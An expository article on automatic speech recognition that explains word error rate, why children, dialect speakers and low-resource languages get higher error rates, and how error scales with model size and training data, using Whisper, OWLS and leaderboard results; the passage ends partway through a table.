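# How speech recognition error falls with model size, and whether larger models close the gap for under-represented speakers

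## Speech recognition, word error rate and under-represented speakers

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. People use it to caption video, dictate documents, transcribe meetings and give spoken commands to phones. The programs, called recognisers, are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's output comes close to the known transcripts of a large set of recordings. Recognisers with more parameters and more training speech make fewer errors, and a simple curve called a power law often fits the decline.

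Error rates differ widely between speakers, which an average does not show. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives rough figures for strong systems around 2023 and 2024: 1.4% of words wrong on English audiobooks, 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers, and about 50% on Bengali and Swahili. Part of that spread comes from the recordings, because conversation is harder to recognize than reading aloud. Phone calls between relatives, for example, reach 11%. The rest is related to who is speaking, and it is unclear whether a larger model removes it.

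### From sound to text

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 per second. Most recognisers first convert it to a more compact form. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a family of models built at OpenAI. Whisper takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound every 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands. Thirty seconds of audio become 3,000 of these slices, called frames.

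The network's encoder converts the frames into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), each of which describes a moment of sound in the context of the sound around it. The decoder turns those vectors into text. This is difficult because a word in ordinary conversation spans about 25 frames, or 250 milliseconds, and the training data doesn't mark which frames belong to which letter. Three current designs handle this problem differently.

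The simplest architecture, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), has no separate decoder. The encoder's output goes straight to a classifier that picks one character for every frame, and a fixed rule then merges repeats. Merging alone would lose double letters. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, frames for "dinner" that spell d-i-i-n-n-n-n-e-r-r merge into "diner". CTC therefore adds a blank symbol to the alphabet. The rule merges repeated characters before it deletes blanks, so two n's with a blank between them both remain. CTC treats each frame's character as independent of the others given the audio, so the model doesn't learn which words tend to follow which.

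An encoder-decoder such as Whisper writes its transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each choice depends on the encoded audio $X$ and on the tokens already written:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X)$$

Because that formula conditions on earlier tokens, the decoder learns a model of language from its training transcripts. This helps when the sound is ambiguous, but it also allows hallucination, in which the decoder produces fluent or repeated words that nobody spoke. The original Whisper models have from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters and were trained on 680,000 hours of audio.

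The third design replaces the decoder with a large language model already trained on text. A typical example is Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, described in the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team. It joins a 300-million-parameter audio encoder to a 1.7-billion-parameter language model through a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into input for the language model. (The 1.7B in the name refers only to the language model, so the whole system has closer to 2 billion parameters.) A later model from the same line, described in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), combines designs by using a small CTC decoder for a first draft and the language model for the final text.

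In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine models of all three kinds on the same English recordings. The table below shows one model of each kind. LibriSpeech contains audiobook readings, and Common Voice contains sentences that volunteers read into their own microphones. The last two columns give the percentage of words wrong.

| Design | Model | Parameters | LibriSpeech | Common Voice |
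|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | Wav2Vec2-large | 317 million | 1.79 | 22.72 |
| Encoder-decoder | Whisper-large-v3 | 1.5 billion | 1.92 | 10.96 |
| Audio encoder and language model | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 1.60 | 7.76 |

The three models have nearly the same word error rate on audiobooks, but differ more on recordings with more varied speakers and microphones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, because the models also differ in size and training data, and the CTC model had trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks.

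### Word error rate

The percentages above are word error rates. To compute one, a scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a human transcript, the reference, so that as few edits as possible turn one into the other. It then counts the words substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$), and divides by the number of words actually spoken ($N$):

$$\text{WER}=100\times\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

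Suppose someone says "she put the red cup on the shelf" and the output is "she has put the bread cup on shelf".

| Spoken | she | – | put | the | red | cup | on | the | shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | she | has | put | the | bread | cup | on | – | shelf |
| Error | | insertion | | | substitution | | | deletion | |

That is three errors over eight spoken words, or 37.5%.

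Insertions increase the numerator of the word error rate but not the denominator, so the rate can exceed 100%. *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, an account by Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz of a 2026 competition in transcribing children's speech, gives an extreme example in which a child said "firetruck" and the output was "why do not you wear". That is one substitution and four insertions for one spoken word, an error rate of 500%.

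Cases like this can strongly affect an average. The same competition's test set includes a fifteen-word utterance that was transcribed perfectly. Averaging the two utterances' error rates gives 250%, while pooling them, with five errors over sixteen words, gives 31%. Pooling is the usual practice, but the choice of method can greatly change the reported error rate for young children, who often speak in single words.

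The odd word order in the firetruck transcript probably comes from normalisation, which standardises both texts before scoring. Typical rules expand "don't" to "do not", strip punctuation and unify spellings, because otherwise the formula would count harmless differences of style as errors. On several datasets, Radford and colleagues saw word error rate drop by up to half after they normalised the text. They warn that rules written while inspecting Whisper's output may give Whisper an unfairly low error rate. Two published error rates are comparable only if they were calculated using the same normaliser.

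Word error rate also weights every word equally. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, tested models on workplace recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and similar details. Two models had word error rates near 10%, but one preserved 87.3% of those details and the other 78.8%.

Character error rate is the same calculation with characters in place of words, and it can also exceed 100%. Researchers use it for Mandarin and other languages whose writing doesn't separate words clearly, and for phonetic transcripts, where each symbol stands for a sound. A near miss usually counts for less than it does in word error rate. Transcribing "red" as "bread" gets the only word wrong, an error rate of 100%, but inserts two letters into a three-letter word, an error rate of 67%.

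### Zero-shot testing and fine-tuning

A zero-shot test evaluates a model as released, without further training on the target speakers. Radford and colleagues favour such tests because human transcribers also normally work without practice on the recordings in question. Models trained on LibriSpeech had matched a human on that dataset but made roughly twice as many errors as a human on others, so their LibriSpeech scores were a poor guide to their accuracy on unfamiliar recordings.

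Fine-tuning means training a released model further on speech from the target group or task. *Speech Recognition for Early Learning*, a page from DrivenData, the company that ran the children's competition, describes a version of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B fine-tuned on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children. Fine-tuning may adjust every parameter or only a small added set, but either way the model stays about the same size, so it is natural to compare fine-tuning with buying or building a larger model. Researchers can also train a model from scratch on the target speech alone. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (Ying, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) compares all three approaches.

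### Who is under-represented

Under-represented speakers are those whose speech is scarce in the training data, even if there are many of them. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment by foundations and AI companies, puts the number of people whose languages are under-represented in today's AI models at 3.4 billion.

Speakers of low-resource languages are the largest under-represented group. These languages have little transcribed speech available for training, often under a few dozen hours. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) describes a leading commercial recogniser of December 2026 that covers 65 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Even covered languages may have little training data. Of Whisper's original 680,000 hours, 117,000 were spread over 96 languages other than English. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained models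 with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters on public speech in 150 languages, but they had under 35 hours for each of the 50 languages with the least data.

Speakers of minority accents and dialects may be under-represented even in a language with plenty of recordings. An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect can also differ in words and grammar. The Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* (2026) summarises a study by Lai, van Hell and Lipski, who compared one recogniser's output for readers from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania. The recogniser got vowels wrong more often for the Tennesseans, and half of the errors for that group traced back to the Southern Vowel Shift, a regional change in how people pronounce vowels. A spot-check offers thin evidence that a newer system makes the same errors. In the best-known study in this area, Koenecke and colleagues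 found in 2020 that five commercial systems made roughly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers.

Children are the third group, and error rates are very high for the youngest. In June 2025 DrivenData reported word error rates for leading systems of 6 to 7% on adult speech and 40 to 76% on speech from children under six. The two ranges come from different recordings, and the child figures cover only Whisper and a version of it fine-tuned on children's speech, but correcting for these differences could not plausibly close the gap.

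Children's speech is harder to recognise for several reasons. A child's vocal tract is shorter than an adult's, which raises its resonant frequencies, called formants. Listeners and recognisers use formants to tell vowels apart, so a child's vowel can resemble a different adult vowel. Children's voices are also higher in pitch. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that pitch falls to adult levels during the teenage years. *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) notes that children's speech also varies more than adults', both between children and between utterances by the same child.

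Children are also still learning to articulate, so "banana" comes out as "nana" and "cup" as "tup". They use short phrases and unconventional grammar. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) treats pronunciation ability as a distinct cause of error that depends on age and vocabulary difficulty. Mispronunciation also complicates scoring, because someone has to decide whether the correct transcript of "nana" is "nana" or "banana". Ying and colleagues found that the standard collections of child speech follow different conventions for mispronunciations and hesitations.

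Recordings of child speech for training models are hard to get. Collecting them requires parental consent, young children can't sit and read for hours, and some existing recordings are too sensitive to share. The competition's 515 hours count as a large collection of child speech, but they amount to less than a thousandth of the audio used to train Whisper's first version.

### Two expectations about larger models

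Some researchers expect disparities to shrink as general models grow. Chen and colleagues found that error fell on their 50 lowest-resource languages when they enlarged the model without changing the training data. They wrote, "Larger models can mitigate bias and improve the fairness of speech technologies." This is plausible because a larger network has more capacity for many languages and voices, and what it learns from well-recorded speakers may carry over to others who share some of their sounds or words. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* similarly argues that a design with a language model inside can handle dialects and many languages "more naturally" than one that matches sounds from the bottom up. A language model can use context to predict likely words, which ought to help it recognize "pasketti" as "spaghetti".

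Others expect under-represented groups to stay behind until someone collects their speech. DrivenData holds that better recognition of children requires more representative data and models built for them. The Gates Foundation and its partners say of the world's languages that "the barrier is no longer the technology" and call for gathering data with speakers' consent. The reasoning is that making a model larger adds no new recordings. If the training data includes hardly any examples of a vowel shift or a four-year-old's consonants, more capacity may just improve the model's fit to everyone else. Chen and colleagues themselves found a similar limit in speech translation, where larger models were barely better at translating Japanese into English, for which they had one hour of training data. Translation is harder than transcription, so this result only hints at what happens in recognition.

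Language models might even make recognition worse for under-represented speakers. The models' training text is mostly standard written English, so a decoder that strongly favors familiar phrasing could replace a dialect speaker's words with more conventional ones. Ginjala and colleagues compared nine models to test whether this happens.

Both sides can agree that larger models lower error for nearly everybody. They disagree about whether the worst-served speakers catch up, and the answer can depend on whether the gap is measured as the difference between the two groups' error rates or as their ratio. Model size can also get credit for improvements that have other causes. A company that releases a larger model has often trained it on more speech as well, perhaps including more from the under-represented group, so a better score for that group does not show whether the larger size helped it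 catch up.

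## Predicting word error rate from model size

Commercial releases often change model size and training data together, so isolating the effect of size requires a family of models with the same design, training data and training settings but different numbers of parameters. Researchers can fit a curve to the error rates of such a family and use it to predict a new model's error rate before training it. These curves closely match the error rates of the models used to fit them, but the simplest curve has overestimated how much error falls in English for models larger than those.

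### Fitting the curve

The work starts with at least four or five models, spread over as wide a range of sizes as the budget allows, and scored on the same recordings with the same normaliser. Plot word error rate against parameters with both axes logarithmic, so that equal distances stand for equal multiples. If the points lie on a straight line, the relation is a power law:

$$E(N)=\beta N^{-\alpha}$$

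Here $E(N)$ is the word error rate of a model with $N$ parameters. The constant $\beta$ is the error rate at $N=1$, so if $N$ is measured in billions, $\beta$ is the error rate of a one-billion-parameter model. The scaling exponent $\alpha$ is the steepness of the line. Doubling the model's size multiplies its error by $2^{-\alpha}$, whatever its starting size.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Fall in error per doubling | Growth needed to halve the error |
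|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 18.8% | 10 times |

Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal, as the last column shows. The exponent is easy to find because taking logarithms turns the formula into $\log E=\log\beta-\alpha\log N$, which ordinary linear regression can fit.

The plain power law can't hold forever, since it implies that a large enough model makes no errors at all. Some speech is too indistinct for anyone to transcribe, and some reference transcripts are wrong. A second formula allows for this with an error floor, $E_\infty$:

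$$E(N)=E_\infty+\beta N^{-\alpha}$$

$\beta$ and $\alpha$ now describe only the part of the error above the floor, $E_\infty$. On logarithmic axes, the line flattens towards $E_\infty$. Linear regression on the logarithms no longer works directly, so a program tries many combinations of $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $E_\infty$ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between predicted and measured error rates.

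The second formula has three adjustable constants, so it always fits the measured points at least as closely as the first, and a closer fit is not evidence that a floor exists. A better test is to fit both formulas to every model except the largest and see which comes closer to the largest model's error rate. The largest is left out because a forecast has to reach beyond the data, which is much harder than predicting a model in the middle of the range.

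Some variation in word error rate is unavoidable, even between models of the same size. *Earlybird* (2026) describes a recogniser with 29 million parameters. Its developers trained it three times, changing only the random seed, and got word error rates up to half a percentage point apart. That much variation can easily make a model score worse than a slightly smaller one.

### Acoustic loss, rescoring and Whisper

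The first scaling curves for speech measured how well models predicted sound, rather than their word error rate. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained networks at Amazon to predict upcoming frames of sound from earlier ones, using 23,000 hours of untranscribed English voice commands. Each network's loss measured how far its predicted frames were from the real ones. The fitted curve included a floor below which the loss would not fall, and its exponent for model size was only 0.016. When size was the bottleneck, cutting the loss by 5% took 24.6 times as many parameters.

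That exponent can't be compared with one for word error rate, because a small change in acoustic loss may correspond to a large change in the number of words wrong. Droppo and Elibol left the relationship between the two measures for later work. Their more lasting result is that LSTMs and transformers both levelled off at the same loss, which suggested to them that the minimum loss depends on the recordings and the task rather than the model.

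Gu, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring Models*, fitted word error rate itself, but only for one component of a recogniser. In their system a first model proposes a list of candidate transcripts. A second model, with 5 to 700 million parameters, then reorders the list. This arrangement has a floor that one can calculate in advance, since reordering can't produce a transcript that isn't on the list. Always picking the best candidate would have cut the first model's errors by 66%. Gu and colleagues therefore rescaled the error rate so that 0 meant this floor and 1 meant no improvement on the first model:

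$$E_{\text{norm}}=\frac{E_{\text{second}}-E_{\text{best}}}{E_{\text{first}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

When Gu and colleagues trained the second model from scratch, its size made no difference, even with 95,300 hours of transcribed speech, because the amount of data was the limiting factor. Larger models did better only when they had first been trained on a large body of text. Making the model ten times larger then reduced error about as much as using 5.3 times as much transcribed speech, though by the fitted formula this removes only about 4% of the rescaled error. Gu and colleagues concluded that the larger models made better use of what they had learned from text, rather than learning more from the speech. If that holds more widely, a larger model helps a group of speakers to the extent that its earlier training contains something useful about them.

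Whisper provides the first curve of error against model size for complete recognisers tested zero-shot on a wide range of English. Radford and colleagues published error rates on 14 English test sets for each model size. The table shows the average error rate for each of the original multilingual models and how much error fell per doubling in size from the previous model. It omits the later large-v2, whose training differed in several ways.

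| Model | Parameters | Mean error (%) | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 21.7 | – |
| base | 74 million | 17.6 | 20% |
| small | 244 million | 14.0 | 13% |
| medium | 769 million | 12.5 | 6% |
| large | 1.55 billion | 12.1 | 4% |

Each doubling of model size reduced error by a smaller percentage than the one before, whereas a plain power law would give the same percentage in every row. The last step was even weaker than its average suggests, because error rose on eight of the 14 test sets and nearly all of the improvement came from one set of meetings recorded with distant microphones, where the rate fell from 43.0% to 37.1%. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) reports similar diminishing returns across Whisper sizes on a different collection of tests.

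Radford and colleagues suspected that Whisper was approaching human accuracy in English. They had sent 25 recordings to professional transcription services, and the all-human services beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point. In other languages, where error was higher, accuracy kept improving with model size. So the gap between English and another language can narrow simply because accuracy in English has stopped improving.

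### OWLS

Whisper's five sizes and private training data limit its use for studying scaling. Chen and colleagues released OWLS in February 2025 to reduce these limitations. For the size experiment, they trained seven models, with 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 9 and 18 billion parameters, on the same 180,000 hours of public audio, about 150,000 for recognition and 30,000 for translation. Every model trained for 675,000 steps on batches of 256 recordings, with the same learning-rate schedule, and split its parameters equally between encoder and decoder. Chen and colleagues chose these settings for stability and comparability, and accepted that individual models might be less accurate than they could have been.

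The models differ in shape as well as size. The 1-billion-parameter model has 32 layers in its encoder and 32 in its decoder, while the 2-billion-parameter model has 16 in each, with every layer twice as wide. This may partly explain why doubling from 1 to 2 billion parameters helped so little in some languages. On FLEURS, a test set of sentences read aloud in 102 languages, English error fell from 9.7% to 9.5% and Russian error rose from 17.5% to 18.5%. Droppo and Elibol had avoided this problem by keeping the ratio of width to depth fixed.

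Chen and colleagues fitted the power law without a floor to each FLEURS language separately. The fits had an $R^2$ near 0.95, meaning that the curves accounted for about 95% of the variation in error. This is strong evidence that error falls regularly with model size within a language. It is weaker evidence about how much error would fall if model size doubled again, because $R^2$ measures how well a curve matches the points it was fitted to, and most of the variation comes from the steep drop among the smallest models.

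They also related error to compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A large model uses more compute per recording, so comparing models at equal compute is a fairer way to choose between them when compute is limited. They saved copies of each model throughout training and scored them on English, Spanish and Turkish. At a fixed size, compute predicted the average error with an $R^2$ of about 0.82, well enough for a developer to estimate a model's final error from its early progress. Smaller models reached low error rates with less compute, so when compute is limited, a small model trained for longer can beat a large one stopped early.

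Running a large model also takes a lot of compute, which a small model could use to search more thoroughly for the right transcript. Beam search does this by tracking several candidate transcripts at once and choosing the best at the end. Chen and colleagues ran four models with similar amounts of compute, 36 to 49 trillion operations, on LibriSpeech's harder test set, test-other.

| Parameters | Candidates kept | Word error rate (%) |
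|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 10 | 8.33 |
| 2 billion | 4 | 4.69 |
| 4 billion | 2 | 4.52 |
| 9 billion | 1 | 4.52 |

More search did not make up for a model being 36 times smaller. But the 4-billion-parameter model tied with the 9-billion one, and the 2-billion model was only 0.17 points behind, so most of the benefit of size was already present at 2 billion parameters.

### A worked forecast

Chen and colleagues averaged English error over six collections, which include meetings, audiobooks, TED talks and parliamentary speeches. The average fell from 12.1% at 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3% at 9 billion. Two points are enough to determine a plain power law:

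$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(12.1/6.3)}{\ln(9/0.25)}=\frac{0.653}{3.584}\approx 0.18$$

Since $2^{-0.18}$ is about 0.88, the curve predicts that each doubling of model size removes about 12% of the errors. Going from 2 to 9 billion parameters multiplies size by 4.5, so the predicted cut is 24% ($4.5^{-0.18}\approx 0.76$). The observed cut was 11.3%, less than half the predicted one.

The shortfall arises because error fell faster than the two-point line up to 2 billion parameters, then more slowly. A cut of 11.3% to reach 6.3% implies an error rate of about 7.1% for the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 8.3% on the line. The exponent is 0.26 up to that size, or 16% less error per doubling, and 0.08 beyond it, or 5% less. An exponent of 0.18 averages the two, so it is too low for the first range and too high for the second.

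The formula with a floor can follow this bend. Fitted to the three error rates (12.1%, 7.1% and 6.3%), it gives a floor of about 6.0% and an exponent near 0.8 for the error above the floor. For an 18-billion-parameter model, the plain formula predicts an error rate of 5.6% and the formula with a floor predicts 6.2%. Continuing the slope between 2 and 9 billion parameters gives 6.0%. However, three points exactly determine the formula's three constants, so this fit does not test whether the floor is real.

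OWLS allows a proper test because Chen and colleagues published error rates for individual model sizes. The next table shows both formulas fitted by least squares to the six models from 0.25 to 9 billion parameters, along with their forecasts for the seventh, at 18 billion. Test-clean is the easier of LibriSpeech's two test sets.

| Test set | Forecast, no floor (%) | Forecast, with floor (%) | Observed at 18 billion (%) |
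|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| FLEURS English | 6.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| FLEURS German | 7.1 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

The plain power law predicted too low an error rate in all three cases. On LibriSpeech, error fell steadily to 1.9% at 9 billion parameters, but the 18-billion model scored 2.0% when the forecast was 1.5%. The increase from 1.9% is within the noise, but the forecast was clearly too low. Adding a floor gave a closer forecast in all three cases, though it was too high for both FLEURS languages, where the 18-billion model's error fell below the supposed floors of 8.5% and 10.0%.

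A fitted floor is therefore a poor guide to the lowest error possible. It mostly reflects how the curve flattened over the sizes tested. The two formulas are more useful together, as a range. The observed error lay between the two forecasts for FLEURS and matched the higher one for LibriSpeech. Three tests on one family of models are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest how far to trust a forecast one doubling ahead. A forecast several doublings ahead depends mainly on the choice of formula.

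Even a floor that passes such a test may come from the training method rather than the recordings. Chen and colleagues also tested Canary, a model from another developer. It reached 1.5% on LibriSpeech test-clean, where OWLS had stopped at 2.0%, so the recordings allow a lower error rate than OWLS achieved. Training an 18-billion-parameter OWLS model on twice as much audio left its error rate at 2.0%, so the limit on this test probably comes from another part of the method. Using identical settings for every model size may be one cause, since settings that suit a small model may not suit a very large one.

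Researchers have placed the error floor too high before. In 2015, "Deep Speech 2" reported an error rate of 5.3% on the same test, slightly better than the 5.8% measured for humans, and suggested that general-purpose systems had little room left to improve on clean read speech. By 2021 the best error rate had fallen to 1.4%, according to Radford and colleagues.

The English curve from OWLS also calls for caution because the models' training data included the training portions of all six English collections in the average, and of FLEURS. The tests therefore measured accuracy on familiar kinds of recording, whereas Whisper's curve came from unfamiliar ones. A forecast for speakers or settings missing from the training data needs a curve fitted to recordings of them.

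### Recognisers built on language models

OWLS scaled its encoder and decoder together, so a single parameter count could describe model size. Newer recognisers often attach a modest audio encoder to a much larger language model, so two models with the same total can have very different designs. Chen and colleagues note that when the encoder and decoder are unequal, the scaling law can treat their sizes as separate variables. Nobody seems to have fitted such a law for recognisers built on language models, but several developers have released models in more than one size, which gives a rough idea of what the encoder and the language model each contribute.

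*FireRedASR* (2025) has the cleanest comparison for the encoder. It enlarges the encoder from 86 to 710 million parameters while keeping the language model fixed, and measures character error rate on four Mandarin test sets. For the language model, the best evidence comes from pairs of released models on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers run by Hugging Face. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranking and lists two sizes of IBM's Granite Speech 3.3. Codesota's *Word error rate, ranked*, a copy of the leaderboard from May 2026, also lists two sizes of Mistral's Voxtral. In both pairs, most of the added parameters are in the language model.

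| Model family | Part enlarged | Parameters | Error (%) | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireRedASR-LLM | Audio encoder | 86 million to 710 million | 3.29 to 3.05 | 2.5% |
| Granite Speech 3.3 | Mainly language model | 2 billion to 8 billion | 6.00 to 5.76 | 2.0% |
| Voxtral | Mainly language model | 3 billion to 24 billion | 7.05 to 6.62 | 2.1% |

These falls are far smaller than the 12% average in OWLS, and smaller even than the 5% between its 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. Doubling the encoder seems to help about as much as doubling the language model, but doubling a small encoder adds far fewer parameters. Adding about 0.6 billion parameters to FireRedASR removed 7% of its errors, while adding 21 billion to Voxtral removed 6%. The comparison mixes languages and test sets, and the commercial pairs may differ in more than size, so only the broad contrast is reliable.

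A plausible explanation is that the language model can't recover sounds that the encoder has lost. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) compares a 2-billion-parameter model with a 30-billion-parameter one that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, and reports only a modest difference in English error. It explains this in nearly the same way, arguing that the encoder picks up most of the information that transcription requires.

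*Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (Mu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested how to train such a system, using a Whisper encoder, a 7-billion-parameter language model and up to 10,000 hours of Mandarin speech. Training the encoder on the target speech before connecting it to the language model gave an average character error rate of 8.23%. Waiting to train the encoder until a final stage, when all the parts were trained together, gave 10.43% and used twice the compute. Training the encoder first therefore cut errors by 21% without adding parameters, nearly as much as two doublings of model size would at the OWLS average. Switching to a larger encoder then cut error on meeting recordings from 9.45% to 7.90%, though the larger encoder had also been trained on more speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) takes a similar approach but divides the work more clearly between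 encoder and language model, and reports strong accuracy with 2.3 billion parameters in total.

Mu and colleagues also published a scaling law:

$$L=28.24\,C^{-0.18}$$

In this formula, $L$ is the average character error rate and $C$ is the total training compute, in units of $10^{15}$ operations. The exponent matches the one for English in OWLS only by coincidence. Mu and colleagues kept the model the same size and varied the hours of speech in the later stages of training. Their total also includes the fixed compute used to prepare the encoder, so five times the speech counts as only twice the compute. The same results have an exponent of about 0.08 when plotted against hours of speech. Anyone using a published exponent therefore needs to check which quantity is on the horizontal axis.

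### The best English error rates in late 2026

The Open ASR Leaderboard ranks speech recognisers by their average error on several English test sets, including meetings, company earnings calls, audiobooks and talks. In March 2026, Srivastav and colleagues reported that Cohere's Transcribe had the lowest average, at 5.42%. By May, IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite Speech 4.1 led Codesota's copy of the leaderboard with 5.33%. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), from November, puts the top systems at around 4.4%.

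Part of that last drop could come from changes to the test. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) reports that the organisers added private recordings during the year, so averages from different months may cover different speech. Error rates are much lower on a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the September leader had an error rate of 1.7%, down from 4.7% for its developer's previous model. At an exponent of 0.18, that reduction would require a model more than 250 times larger, so most of it almost certainly came from better data or training.

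The leaderboard also shows how badly size predicts error across different families of models. These are some of its entries from March 2026:

| Model | Parameters | Languages | Mean English error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Speech 4.0 | 1 billion | 6 | 5.52 |
| Granite Speech 3.3 | 8 billion | 5 | 5.76 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 0.6 billion | 1 | 6.05 |
| Parakeet TDT v3 | 0.6 billion | 25 | 6.32 |
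| Voxtral Small | 24 billion | 8 | 6.62 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.55 billion | 99 | 7.44 |
| Omnilingual ASR v2 | 7 billion | 1,676 | 8.14 |

IBM's newer model beat its predecessor with an eighth of the parameters. Nvidia's Parakeet lost a little accuracy in English when its developers added 24 languages without making it larger. Someone choosing between these models would learn more from their test results than from their sizes. A scaling curve only estimates how much error would change if a developer enlarged one particular model and kept everything else the same.

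Very small models have also improved at a fixed size. The 29-million-parameter recogniser in *Earlybird* has an average word error rate of 11.7% on the leaderboard's English sets, slightly better than the 12.2% of Whisper's 39-million-parameter English model. But with other people talking in the background, its error rate rises to 32.0%, against 8.9% for Whisper base, which has 74 million parameters. Large commercial systems can differ just as sharply in harder conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation software and found error rates of 7.4% for Zoom's recogniser and 7.3% for GPT-Live on quiet English. On whispered speech, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8% respectively.

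## Separating the effect of training data from that of model size

OpenAI has released three versions of its largest Whisper model, each with 1.55 billion parameters. It trained the second version for longer, with extra regularisation (deliberate disruption that discourages a network from memorising), and trained the third on more speech. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) evaluated all three on 14 English test sets, along with a cut-down "turbo" version about half the size.

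| Version | Parameters | Mean error (%) | African American interviews (%) | Parliamentary speeches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v1 | 1.55 billion | 12.2 | 19.4 | 7.3 |
| large-v2 | 1.55 billion | 12.1 | 16.2 | 7.3 |
| large-v3 | 1.55 billion | 11.7 | 18.7 | 9.5 |
| large-v3-turbo | 0.81 billion | 12.1 | 18.6 | 12.2 |

Error on the interviews fell by 3.2 points and then rose by 2.5 while model size stayed the same. The turbo version has the same average error as large-v2 with half the parameters, so someone who compared only those two would conclude that size makes no difference.

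The effect of size was also hard to isolate in Ngo and colleagues' own English-only models, which copy Whisper's design. On the same 440,000 hours of speech, their 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average error of 13.0%, slightly worse than the 12.8% of their 769-million-parameter model. When they retrained the larger model on 680,000 hours, its error fell to 12.6%. These differences are small enough to be noise, and Ngo and colleagues hadn't tuned the training settings for each size, but they show how a larger model can seem no better than a smaller one when something else limits its performance.

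### Changing one thing at a time

The OWLS size experiment trained larger models on the same speech. Isolating the effect of data requires training a model of fixed size on more speech.

It is easiest to hold the speech data constant when every model is trained from scratch, but most researchers only have the resources to fine-tune models that were already trained on different data. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, Zolkepli (2026) fine-tuned 24 released models on the same 82 hours of speech in 50 low-resource languages. Within a model family, larger models made fewer errors. Whisper's average character error rate was 25.7% for tiny, 16.9% for small and 13.5% for large-v3. Across families, size predicted very little about error rate. w2v-BERT 2.0, with 0.58 billion parameters, reached 12.7%, while Nvidia's 32-billion-parameter Nemotron reached 15.8%. The models that did best had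 also been trained on the most languages before fine-tuning, so sharing the same 82 hours did not remove the differences in their training data.

Training settings can also differ between model sizes. *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) compares three sizes of Whisper fine-tuned on the same 113 hours of Pashto. Error fell by 2.24 points from base to small and by 1.52 points from small to turbo, with each model 3.3 times as large as the one before. But the learning rates differed, and only one of the three runs used augmentation (altered copies of the recordings), so the paper describes the results as practical performance rather than a controlled test of size.

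Every OWLS model trained on about 173 million recordings, counting repeats, so a model with a sixteenth of the data went through each recording 16 times as often. Comparing models of the same size trained on different amounts of speech therefore measures whether new speech is more useful than repeated speech, given the same compute. Radford and colleagues instead stopped training their Whisper models when error on held-out speech stopped improving, so the models with less data also got less compute. Both designs are valid, but they can produce different curves of error against amount of training data.

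Repeating clips is a poor substitute for adding new speech, at least in fine-tuning. When Zolkepli presented the same number of clips, counting repeats, but drew them from ten times as much data, character error rate was 9.7 points lower.

### More hours for the same model

Radford and colleagues trained six versions of the 769-million-parameter Whisper model, each on a different amount of speech from the same collection. The table shows each version's average error on 12 English test sets and on the FLEURS languages that Whisper covers.

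| Hours | English error (%) | Fall per doubling | Multilingual error (%) | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | – | 92.4 | – |
| 6,811 | 19.6 | 36% | 72.7 | 21% |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 27% | 56.6 | 22% |
| 27,243 | 12.3 | 15% | 45.0 | 20% |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 11% | 36.4 | 19% |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 3% | 29.2 | 6% |

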